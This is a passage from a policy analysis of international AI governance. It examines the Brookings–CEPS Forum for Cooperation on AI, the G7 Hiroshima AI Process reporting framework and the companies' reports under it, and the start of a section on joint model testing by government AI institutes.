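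Most of these projects supply information or tools. Adherents that found the Principles too general to apply had asked for this kind of help in the OECD's questionnaire. A good catalogue of tests could save a regulator in a small country months of work, but none of the projects on the ministers' list would require a member to use those tests or to keep an unsafe model off its market.

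## The Forum for Cooperation on AI

FCAI's hosts, Brookings and CEPS, write its briefing papers and reports. Governments have no control over what FCAI publishes, whereas the merger with the OECD gave them more control over what GPAI publishes. The officials who attend FCAI meetings do not sign or vote on anything, and they cannot commit their governments.

### Hosts and participants

Brookings and CEPS founded FCAI in 2019 and began holding roundtables in June 2020. Canada, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States took part first, and Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later. Together the seven accounted for almost half of the world's GDP, according to the 2021 Brookings report. Companies, universities and civil society groups also send experts. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, and Elham Tabassi, both of Brookings, lead the forum with Andrea Renda of CEPS.

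No government gave FCAI a mandate, and its recommendations represent only the views of the people who wrote them. In 2021 they published fifteen recommendations and planned to consult the participants, including officials, afterwards. An FCAI report may therefore call on "FCAI governments" to do something that none of the seven has agreed to.

### A session in July 2026

Before the dialogue of 23 July 2026, the hosts sent participants a briefing paper on that summer's international AI meetings and recent US policy, with a reading list and five discussion questions. One was what role large technology companies should play in government-led economic security frameworks. Two panels followed. Nineteen days after the dialogue, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) published the briefing paper and a summary of the meeting in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

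FCAI meets under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The summary therefore attributes views to "several participants" or "one speaker". In the first panel, most participants agreed that AI models need independent evaluators besides the government testing institutes, and that more data should be available on how models behave once people are using them. They suggested distinguishing the information developers should make public from the information they should share only with evaluators. They also discussed AI incident reporting. Incident figures are hard to compare when jurisdictions define an incident differently, so California and New York have coordinated their definitions.

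The second panel spent much of its time on China and Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would need to see evidence of artificial general intelligence before taking catastrophic risks seriously, or whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

The meeting produced no joint statement and assigned no tasks. The closest it came to a next step was a suggestion that a later dialogue consider whether evaluations should happen before a model goes on sale, afterwards or continuously.

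### What the 2021 report asked for

The first ten recommendations in the 2021 report concern regulatory alignment, the next four concern technical standards, and the last calls for joint research. Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies* describes the approach as incremental, with light forms of cooperation leading to more demanding ones. For each recommendation, the 2021 report proposes a level of cooperation, on a scale from exchanging good practices through mutual recognition and harmonisation to joint action, and assesses whether governments could act soon or would need longer.

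"Strengthening International Cooperation on AI", the forum's 2021 report, called a common definition of AI urgent because the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and agreement would become much harder once countries had passed laws with different definitions. For "redlines", meaning uses of AI that all seven governments would reject, it suggested starting with a short list, such as generalised social scoring by governments, and adding to it as agreement grew.

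Another proposal was to keep a shared record of experiments in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator lets firms try out a product under supervision. If governments also aligned the design of their sandboxes, a developer might need to go through only one to enter several markets.

The table compares the main requests with the situation by 2026. Much of the evidence comes from FCAI's own later work, especially *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) and *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026).

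| Request in 2021 | Position by 2026 | Sign that FCAI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of AI | Largely achieved through the OECD text | None; the OECD's work was already under way |
| Shared risk-based approach | Partial; the EU regulates "high-risk" systems by law, while US federal policy is voluntary | None; both had endorsed the idea before the report |
| Agreed redlines | Still under discussion; one participant in 2026 proposed a list of actions to bar AI agents from taking | None; the EU had already proposed banning social scoring |
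| Joint platform for sandboxes | Singapore runs a successful sandbox of its own | None |
| Common approach to auditing | Mutual recognition is still an aim | None |
| Database of AI standards | Achieved; a UK hub lists some 254 adopted or in development | None |
| Constructive Chinese role in standards | Uncertain; the US and China may split over standards for AI agents | None |
| Trade rules that cover AI services | Trade agreements had done little on AI by early 2025, according to Kerry and colleagues | None |
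| Wider access to standards bodies | Small organisations still find the main international body hard to enter | None |
| Large joint research projects | FCAI proposed two subjects; its leads were still urging governments to act in 2024 | FCAI developed the proposal, but there is no sign that it led to a project |

### Influence and coincidence

The definition of AI is the best result in the table, but it also shows why it's hard to give FCAI credit. The recommendation was sensible, and governments largely did what FCAI recommended. But the report's executive summary describes convergence as "already partly underway" and relies on the work of the OECD's experts. The drafters of later laws copied or cited the OECD's definition, while no similar copying or citation connects FCAI's report to the OECD's 2023 revision.

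The EU–US Trade and Technology Council is a similar case. It later worked on definitions, risk and standards, all of which FCAI had recommended, but the council already existed when the report came out, and the report mentions it. Kerry and colleagues describe these later efforts without claiming credit for them.

The report's recommendations and the policies that followed also have a common cause, since the recommendations came from roundtables and interviews with officials who were already working on AI policy. If an official said in 2020 that a government favoured risk-based rules, and the government adopted such rules in 2023, the report predicted the policy but may not have influenced it. The table fits this explanation. Requests that governments were already pursuing generally made the most progress. Trade rules for AI services and a research project on the scale of CERN, the European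 physics laboratory, would have needed a new effort and made almost no progress.

FCAI tried to provide that push for research. In February 2022 it held a roundtable on four possible subjects: climate change, public health, economic measurement, and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without exposing personal details. Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* then recommended climate change and privacy-enhancing technologies. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) still presented joint climate research as a promising idea.

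Other signs of influence are weak. Nadine Dorries, then the UK's digital secretary, called the 2021 report "excellent" and a "helpful step", but she was a guest at its launch event, where praise is expected. According to the Brookings list of dialogues, participants reviewed progress on the recommendations in December 2022, but the list does not include their conclusions.

FCAI may still have had influence that outsiders can't see. An official who changed a draft after a Japanese or Canadian colleague explained a problem would have no reason to cite the conversation, and the Chatham House rule would prevent the official from naming the colleague. Because the confidentiality that allows frank discussion also removes most of the evidence of its effects, FCAI's influence on policy is unproven but can't be ruled out.

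### From regulation to energy and diffusion

FCAI's subjects have changed a good deal. In October 2022 participants discussed how the EU's draft AI Act would check that products comply, and Canada's proposed AI law. They turned to generative AI in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out, and to standards the next month. Dialogues in May and November 2024 dealt with the new AI safety institutes. (The Brookings list dates the second of these to November 2025, but its place in the sequence, and the fact that it came before the institutes' first network meeting, show that it took place in 2024.)

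In July 2025 FCAI discussed "sovereign AI", meaning countries' efforts to control the AI they depend on. In October it held a public event on US plans to export complete packages of American AI technology. Participants discussed data centres' energy and water use in November, and in March 2026 they discussed why advances in AI were not spreading evenly through economies.

The 2021 report included plans for dialogues on government use of AI, data governance and an AI trade agreement. None of the fifteen dialogues from October 2022 to March 2026 was mainly about any of these topics.

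FCAI seems to follow governments' interests more than it sets them. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a similar shift at the India AI Impact Summit, from safety towards adoption and development. The newer subjects may also be easier to discuss, since officials from Washington and Brussels can compare electricity forecasts even if their governments disagree about whether to regulate AI.

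A dialogue without a fixed mandate can change its agenda quickly, and discussing the 2022 agenda for four years would have been of little use. But participants can also move on before finishing a subject, and a request that makes no progress, such as the one for trade rules, can drop off the agenda. FCAI returned to governance in 2026, when participants examined how the growing number of forums and texts fit together.

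### The case for a network

FCAI's leads have argued since 2024 that governments should build on the existing forums rather than put one new body in charge. In May 2024 they presented participants with a "recipe for global governance" that compared the two approaches, and they set out their full case in the 2025 paper.

On the other side, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most powerful AI. The first chapter of *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) is titled "Why the UN Must Lead on Global AI Governance".

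Kerry and colleagues argue that governments need arrangements they can revise quickly, because developers can't fully predict what a new model will do, and a model can change after release when other companies train it further. The nuclear agency, by contrast, took decades and international treaties to set up.

The paper also argues that different problems need different groups of countries. Limits on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible until those two agree. A few countries with the right expertise can work out how to test models for dangerous abilities. Giving poorer countries access to AI takes many more participants, including development banks and companies.

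Small groups of similar countries can also move first and let others join. The OECD principles, for example, grew out of a study of AI that Japan proposed to the G7's digital ministers in 2016. If one forum stalls, governments can continue in another, and they can compare the results of different approaches.

The paper's model is the internet, which has no central government. For example, the board of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages domain names, now answers to the internet's "stakeholders" instead of the US government. Kerry worked on that change, first as an official and later as a lawyer. The paper acknowledges that the internet is also a warning, since it spread harmful information and engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

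The comparison has a larger weakness, because governments have less reason to conform than network operators do. An operator has a strong reason to follow the internet's shared protocols, since ignoring them cuts it off from everyone else, as in the test-method game. A government that relaxes its safety rules isn't cut off from anything and may attract developers, as in the strict-or-lax game. Having nine forums protects against the failure of any one of them, but not against a weakness they share, such as having no inspectors.

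The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members, because the number of possible connections grows that fast. Nine forums form 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs. A good idea can spread between the two forums in each pair, but their texts can also conflict, and a small country must pay someone to follow both.

A central body would not automatically solve these problems. Governments that refuse inspection by the existing forums would probably also refuse it from a UN agency, which would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The network argument is therefore convincing on definitions, research and test methods. On binding limits for developers, it mostly shows that one kind of forum can move faster, but not that either kind can make a reluctant government comply.

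Many experts expect a mixture of institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported growing support for overlapping institutions and noted that even the UN's advisory body assumed there would be several. FCAI's leads want the UN to bring all countries together and help poorer ones get access to AI. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, opposes only a UN "superstructure" over the other efforts. In July 2026, a participant compared the UN's best role to conducting an orchestra.

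### Anchors and hooks

If the network is to stay, someone has to work out how its parts connect. In April 2026 FCAI discussed a method for this from *Decoding AI Governance*, which Partnership on AI published with Microsoft. The method sorts texts into layers, from broad declarations at the top to detailed technical standards at the bottom. It then maps which subjects, such as safety or transparency, the texts in each layer cover. The number of layers grew from eight to fifteen between 2020 and 2025.

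An *anchor* is a text that other efforts build on, and a *hook* is a text that extends an anchor to another layer or subject. A text can be both. For example, the G7's company reporting framework is an anchor for other texts on managing risk, and it becomes a hook when someone links it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

A table could, for example, match each part of Singapore's national AI guidance to the US risk framework, the G7 code and an international management standard. A firm in Singapore that had followed the national guidance could then see which of the other requirements it had already met and do only the remaining work. This kind of interoperability would help small firms most.

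One participant wanted to use that word only for technical systems that exchange data, and to speak of "compatibility" between laws. The participant argued that people may otherwise present a disputed policy choice as a technical necessity. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, others warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundations that the term stops being useful. They considered the OECD's principles and definition among the closest to a universal anchor. They also asked that the map stay up to date and allow for institutions that change roles, such as a safety institute that moves from studying risks to enforcing rules.

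The method shows where texts connect but not how good they are. A firm can satisfy four linked texts with one weak risk assessment, and participants recognised that harmonising rules can reduce them to the lowest common standard. It is also unclear who decides what counts as an anchor, and different users may choose different ones.

### Strengths and limits of unofficial talks

The clearest advantage of a track 1.5 dialogue is that participants can speak candidly. In July 2026, several FCAI participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, even though the United States leads that coalition and is one of FCAI's seven governments. An official would find it hard to say this at a Pax Silica meeting, but in FCAI a US official could hear the criticism without having to defend the policy in public or report a diplomatic dispute.

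FCAI also provides continuity. The United States has had three administrations since the first roundtable, but Kerry and Renda have helped lead the work throughout. A new government can't abolish FCAI, because it didn't create the forum, but it can stop sending officials. Its ministers also don't have to continue a policy just because the hosts remember an earlier discussion of it.

The third advantage is speed. The July briefing covered a US executive order only seven weeks old, and a public summary appeared within three weeks of the meeting. GPAI needs at least two rounds of comments from officials before it can publish a report.

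Critics can reply that outsiders know too little about who is talking. "Several participants" might be officials from four governments or lawyers from four companies, and a reader would judge the same opinion differently in each case. FCAI's defence is that it takes no decisions and publishes more than many private dialogues do, which is reasonable as long as FCAI is only a place to talk. But when its reports use the discussions to support recommendations, readers need some idea of whose views the discussions reflect. The hosts could give the number of officials and company representatives at each session without naming anyone.

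Technology companies fund both of the think tanks that run FCAI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings' donors, and the 2021 report lists Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members of CEPS. Companies also take part in the dialogues, and IBM, another Brookings donor, was on the panel that launched the report. Google's *A Collaborative Approach to AI Governance* quotes FCAI's leads in support of flexible regulation and argues that no single global body can handle AI.

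Brookings replies that it discloses these donors, that the four companies' donations are unrestricted, and that no donation influenced the findings. Public bodies, including the US State Department, have also funded it. Technology companies also disagree with each other about regulation, and OpenAI's founders called for the kind of central regulator that FCAI opposes. There's no evidence that a donor changed a conclusion. Donors could still influence which questions researchers ask and whose views seem moderate, and disclosure helps readers look for that influence but can't rule it out.

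The last objection is that FCAI has only seven member governments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* cites a count by which 118 countries belong to no significant international initiative on governing AI, while seven developed countries belong to all of them. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and argues that Western policymakers overlook the governance arrangements that the rest of the world is building. China is also not a member of FCAI, although Brookings' *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?* describes it as a major research partner of all seven members.

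FCAI's leads defend its small membership by saying that the G7 countries, where companies develop AI fastest, have legal power over those companies and agree with one another more easily. The forum has also held dialogues on AI policy in Africa and Latin America. A small membership does less harm in a forum that makes no decisions, and adding governments with sharply different views would probably make officials more guarded. But early discussions can settle which questions later negotiations will cover, and a session about Africa doesn't give African governments a regular seat. Kerry and colleagues call for much broader outreach to make AI governance legitimate, yet FCAI has the same seven government members as in 2021.

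## The G7 code of conduct and company reporting

Through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), G7 governments have asked organisations that develop advanced AI to follow a code of conduct. Since 2025 the OECD has invited those organisations to publish reports on how they apply the code. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had posted 60 reports, but it does not check their accuracy.

### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

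G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. That December their digital ministers adopted a policy framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists its four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects. The principles are for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the code gives developers more detailed guidance.

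At first nobody monitored whether developers followed the code. Ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 promised to change this, and according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they called on the OECD to work out how. A timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), records that 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025 and version 2.0 on 28 May 2026.

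Governments outside the G7 can support the process through the HAIP Friends Group, which had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps these governments and encourages developers to report.

The Friends Group was wider than the group of countries whose companies could take part. To file a report, an organisation had to be based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in one that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Thirteen members of the Friends Group met none of these conditions, among them Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Their governments had endorsed the HAIP principles, but their companies had no way to report. (Three of the thirteen are EU states, and the EU's own adherence may have been enough for them.)

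### The eleven actions

Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt and disclose a risk policy. They should also invest in security, help users recognise AI-generated content, research ways to reduce harm, work on global problems such as climate change and disease, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The OECD sorts these eleven actions into seven reporting areas. The examples below come from the current questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

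| Reporting area | Actions covered | Example of what organisations report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | The threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How they test systems securely and control AI agents |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether they publish test results and known limitations |
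| Organisational governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Who is finally accountable for decisions about risk |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | Whether they label or watermark AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | Which kinds of safety research they support |
| Human and global interests | 9 | Whether they run projects for public benefit |

The code is more precise than the OECD Principles, but none of its actions sets a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. The OECD instead asks each company to explain where it sets that level. Two companies can therefore both follow the code even if one releases a model that the other would have withheld.

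### From questionnaire to publication

OpenAI's second report, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026, illustrates the procedure. OpenAI is eligible because the United States belongs to the OECD. A company can circulate a Word copy of the questionnaire among its departments, but it has to file the answers online. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how much information the company already has available. This seems optimistic for a company whose lawyers, engineers and security staff have to agree on a public text.

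In version 2.0, the company first states whether it develops models, builds applications on them, or uses AI systems. Symbols beside each of the 31 questions show which roles the question applies to. Many questions have both checkboxes and space for an explanation. Question 14, for example, is about AI agents. A company that has them ticks boxes to show whether it limits what they can do, lets people approve or interrupt their actions, monitors them, and logs what they did.

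The company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information, which stays private. But the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says staff "will not assess or verify the substance", and no other body is responsible for doing so. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the company, with its logo, under a "HAIP Brand", which it describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

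The OECD can remove a company from the Brand page if its report is inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match the report. In the terms of the strict-or-lax game, the penalty *F* is the loss of a logo on a web page, and the chance of detection *d* depends on whether a journalist, researcher or employee exposes the problem. Neither is likely to deter a company with something serious to hide.

Companies must also report at least once every 12 months. OpenAI's first report dates from 15 April 2025 and its second from the third quarter of 2026, more than 14 months later. This gap suggests that the annual rule is loose in practice, though the delay is understandable because version 2.0 came out only at the end of May.

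### The first round

The original questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had answered it. Nine were from Japan, seven from the United States, and two each from Canada and Germany. Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each, and the South Korean one was a preparatory school. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten.

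The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues' list. Data Privacy and AI, a small German consultancy, wrote the shortest and Microsoft the longest. No Japanese report exceeded 18 pages, while five of the seven American ones had more than 20. Length is a poor guide to content, though. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

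Organisations also interpreted the scope of their reports differently. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight answered mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and the rest fell between the two.

### What three studies found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, from September 2025, reviewed the first 20 reports and summarised the practices in each of the seven areas. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations, most of them Japanese and four of them American, and then held a consultation meeting. Both studies covered only organisations that had chosen to report. Bogen and colleagues, from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, also sought other views. They read all 24 reports, interviewed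 people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses, including some from people who knew little about HAIP. Kerry and Tabassi, two of FCAI's three leaders, were co-authors.

The most favourable findings came from the OECD itself, which reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (OECD, 2025). Large technology firms generally had more advanced practices. Hersey (2025), writing about the same review in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, stressed how much the reports varied, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure.

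Bogen and colleagues found that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so companies could confirm that they had a privacy policy without describing how they remove personal details from training data. They also found that most reports did not separate measures already in place from planned ones. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores that would show whether the tests worked. Large developers, which had the staff to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail than small ones and sent readers to documents on their own websites.

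A standard format would help readers, but companies have mixed feelings about one. The Tokyo researchers proposed a system for scoring or ranking reports, and the companies they interviewed objected. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on reputation, because a careful company gains little from its report if customers can't tell it from a careless company's. But a company that suspects it would rank low has good reason to prefer that reports stay hard to compare.

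The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. They were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so awareness among ordinary business users is probably lower still. Organisations that had reported were also asked whether doing so had prompted them to change their policies. This is the closest any of the three studies came to measuring the framework's effect, but the study gives no count of the answers.

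Three of Brookings' donors (Google, Microsoft and Amazon) filed reports, and Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the Brookings study, has since joined Amazon Web Services. The study is nevertheless more critical than the OECD's, and anyone can check its account against the reports, which are public.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on the same question

The first reports from Anthropic and OpenAI appeared nine minutes apart on the evening of 15 April 2025. The first question in the reports was how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones.

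Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in roughly 300 words. It explains that a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can release it, and that one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. It also names eight kinds of risk, from help with biological attacks to unfair treatment of some users, and sorts risks into those the company accepts, those it must reduce and those it must avoid.

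A reader could not tell from the two answers alone which company is stricter. OpenAI's answer shows what each rating triggers but not how capable a model must be to receive it, which is covered in its separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's answer contains nothing to compare. This doesn't mean Anthropic had thought less about the subject, since its report refers elsewhere to its public Responsible Scaling Policy. But a company can edit its website at any time, so someone who follows the link in 2027 may not find what was there in April 2025.

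A later question was whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Both companies answered "yes". Their answers are directly comparable but give the reader almost no information.

Even in its fuller answers, OpenAI tends to report its efforts more than the results. For example, it describes working with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, before releasing GPT-4o. Their findings are in a separate linked document.

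Version 2.0 should make comparison somewhat easier. Companies can now tick a box if they have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, so the OECD can count how many have. But a company with a very high threshold would tick the same box as one with a low threshold, and the difference would show only in the written answer that follows.

### The reports of 2026

Thirty-one organisations filed reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026. Nine were French, seven Japanese, six American and four Canadian, with one each from Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea. No French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Similarly, Japan had started the process and supplied the largest group in the first round. Participation seems to rise considerably when a government promotes the framework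 at home, and French participation may be hard to sustain once the presidency moves on.

Twenty-five organisations reported during 2025, including the Indian company Infosys, which joined in late December. By mid-November 2026, 16 of them had apparently filed again.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* points out that the new mix of tick boxes and written answers lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The clearest results so far concern AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, for purposes including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks agents pose, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's whole life.

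Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system and not just the model. They look at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory available to it, and the other systems it connects to. This matters because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payments than when it can only draft emails. Being small doesn't seem to prevent a company from doing this, as one of the eight has fewer than ten employees. The true number may be higher, since the questionnaire has no separate box for this practice and some companies may not have mentioned it. It could also be lower, because nobody has checked that the eight do what they describe.

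### Which frontier developers reported

Participation among the companies that build the most capable models is good but incomplete.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, up to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Cohere (Canada) | No report | Reported |
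| Mistral AI (France) | No report | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Only about 20 of them had done so by 19 November. The others still have time because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next review from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

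Chinese companies are not eligible to report because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and does not adhere to the Recommendation. Meta and xAI are eligible but have not reported, and the OECD cannot make them. A voluntary scheme tends to attract companies that already have presentable practices, so the published practices probably look better than those of the industry as a whole.

### Overlap with the EU's AI Act

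Many of the companies that report to the OECD also have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models can use an EU code of practice to show that they meet theirs. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the Act and this code, and the results appear in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Eighty per cent of the HAIP questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and 58% of these align strongly or partly with those rules. That is about 46% of all the questions. The rest either align weakly or cover matters that the EU rules don't.

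The overlap mainly helps companies that have already gathered evidence for the EU, which they can reuse in a HAIP report. A HAIP report does not discharge any duty under the Act, so this is modest interoperability, well short of mutual recognition. The OECD states on its website that participation is not compliance with, or equivalent to, any other framework.

Much of what a developer prepares under the EU rules goes to regulators in confidence, but the OECD publishes HAIP reports in full and tells companies to leave out anything confidential. A company may therefore have to answer the same question twice, in detail for EU regulators and in general terms for the public. HAIP reports also cover subjects from elsewhere. For example, the questions about usage statistics and testing in less common languages reflect commitments that developers made at the New Delhi summit.

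Hersey found that companies emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance. Some of the good practice in the reports therefore seems to result from the AI Act rather than from HAIP, which has made it visible.

### Common terms and missing checks

Supporters of the framework argue that it gets organisations in many countries to describe their work under the same headings and in the same words. They don't usually claim that it forces companies to behave better. Version 2.0 defines agents, deployers and model developers, and takes its description of red teaming (testing a system by imitating an attacker) from the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. Bogen and colleagues think public reporting can help companies converge on shared terms and evaluations, and later help the wider AI governance community move towards shared standards.

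This is plausible, because once customers and regulators are used to one questionnaire, a company has little reason to invent its own, as in the test-method game. But a shared vocabulary does not remove the temptation to hide a weak safeguard, because a company that admits to one alone may lose business to a rival that keeps quiet.

Companies also report internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Filling in the questionnaire can show a firm that two departments each thought the other was responsible for a risk. Salesforce, which has reported twice, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that openness can win customers. These accounts come from companies that volunteered to report and have an interest in looking responsible, but the internal benefits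 don't depend on outsiders believing the reports.

The lack of verification is the most serious weakness. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what result. They do not ask the OECD to audit companies, which would need expertise and powers it does not have. Version 2.0 meets a small part of this proposal. Companies now tick whether outsiders have tested their systems and whether a government AI safety institute took part, but these answers don't show what the institute found.

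It is also unclear who the reports are for. A hospital choosing a medical chatbot wants to know how often it makes mistakes and where patients' data goes. A regulator may be more interested in who can stop a release, and a researcher in how practices change from year to year. A company that tries to satisfy all of them will tend to write in generalities. Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations name their intended readers, but the OECD did not add a question about this. Visitors to its website can filter reports by country and date, but not by the organisation's size or role. Those filters would be more useful to someone comparing suppliers.

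Developers also helped design the questions they answer. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that leading AI developers informed the original version, and Microsoft says it contributed to the task force behind version 2.0, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. Their involvement probably made the questionnaire more practical, and it may also help explain why the questionnaire contains so few requests for numbers. Still, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the first version had filed a report by late 2025.

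Governments could give companies stronger reasons to take reporting seriously, for example by favouring suppliers with good reports when they buy AI systems, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. The G7's leaders have so far shown little sign of doing this. The texts from their Évian summit in June 2026 did not mention HAIP, although the OECD had launched version 2.0 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers only weeks before. The leaders instead discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The summit also produced a proposal for a forum on AI standards.

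## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

The OECD publishes companies' accounts of their own models without checking them. Government AI institutes can test models themselves, and ten of them have compared their methods through the testing network since November 2024. In their three published joint exercises, the institutes learned a good deal about how to test models but did not judge whether any model was safe enough to release.

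### From the Seoul statement to ten members

A government AI institute employs technical staff who choose or write test questions, run them on a model, score the answers and advise the government on the results. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023 because they wanted to be able to evaluate the most advanced models themselves, TIME reported. By May 2024, Japan and Singapore had followed, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council.

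In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, published by the UK government. It affirmed that they should work together but left much of the practical work for later. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* urged the network's members to settle their objectives, deliverables and timelines before their first meeting, which took place in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The United States became the network's first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three initial subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses), and risk assessment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the announcements included more than $11 million for research on AI-generated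 content.

The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not members, while Kenya joined without signing it.

### Who can demand access to a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, but an institute needs either legal authority or the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

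Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can do this when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026.

The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under agreements with their developers, though a 2026 executive order also deals with access before release. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so testers can see what the underlying model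 can do. The UK institute has also relied on developers' consent. Most other institutes do research and advise their governments, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes all the members as "technical organisations".

Voluntary access can be extensive, as the versions without safeguards show, but it lasts only as long as the developer agrees. The joint exercises have not tested this difference between the members. They relied mainly on open-weight models, and the last one took place a year before the EU's powers applied.

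### The 2024 pilot: one model, three scores

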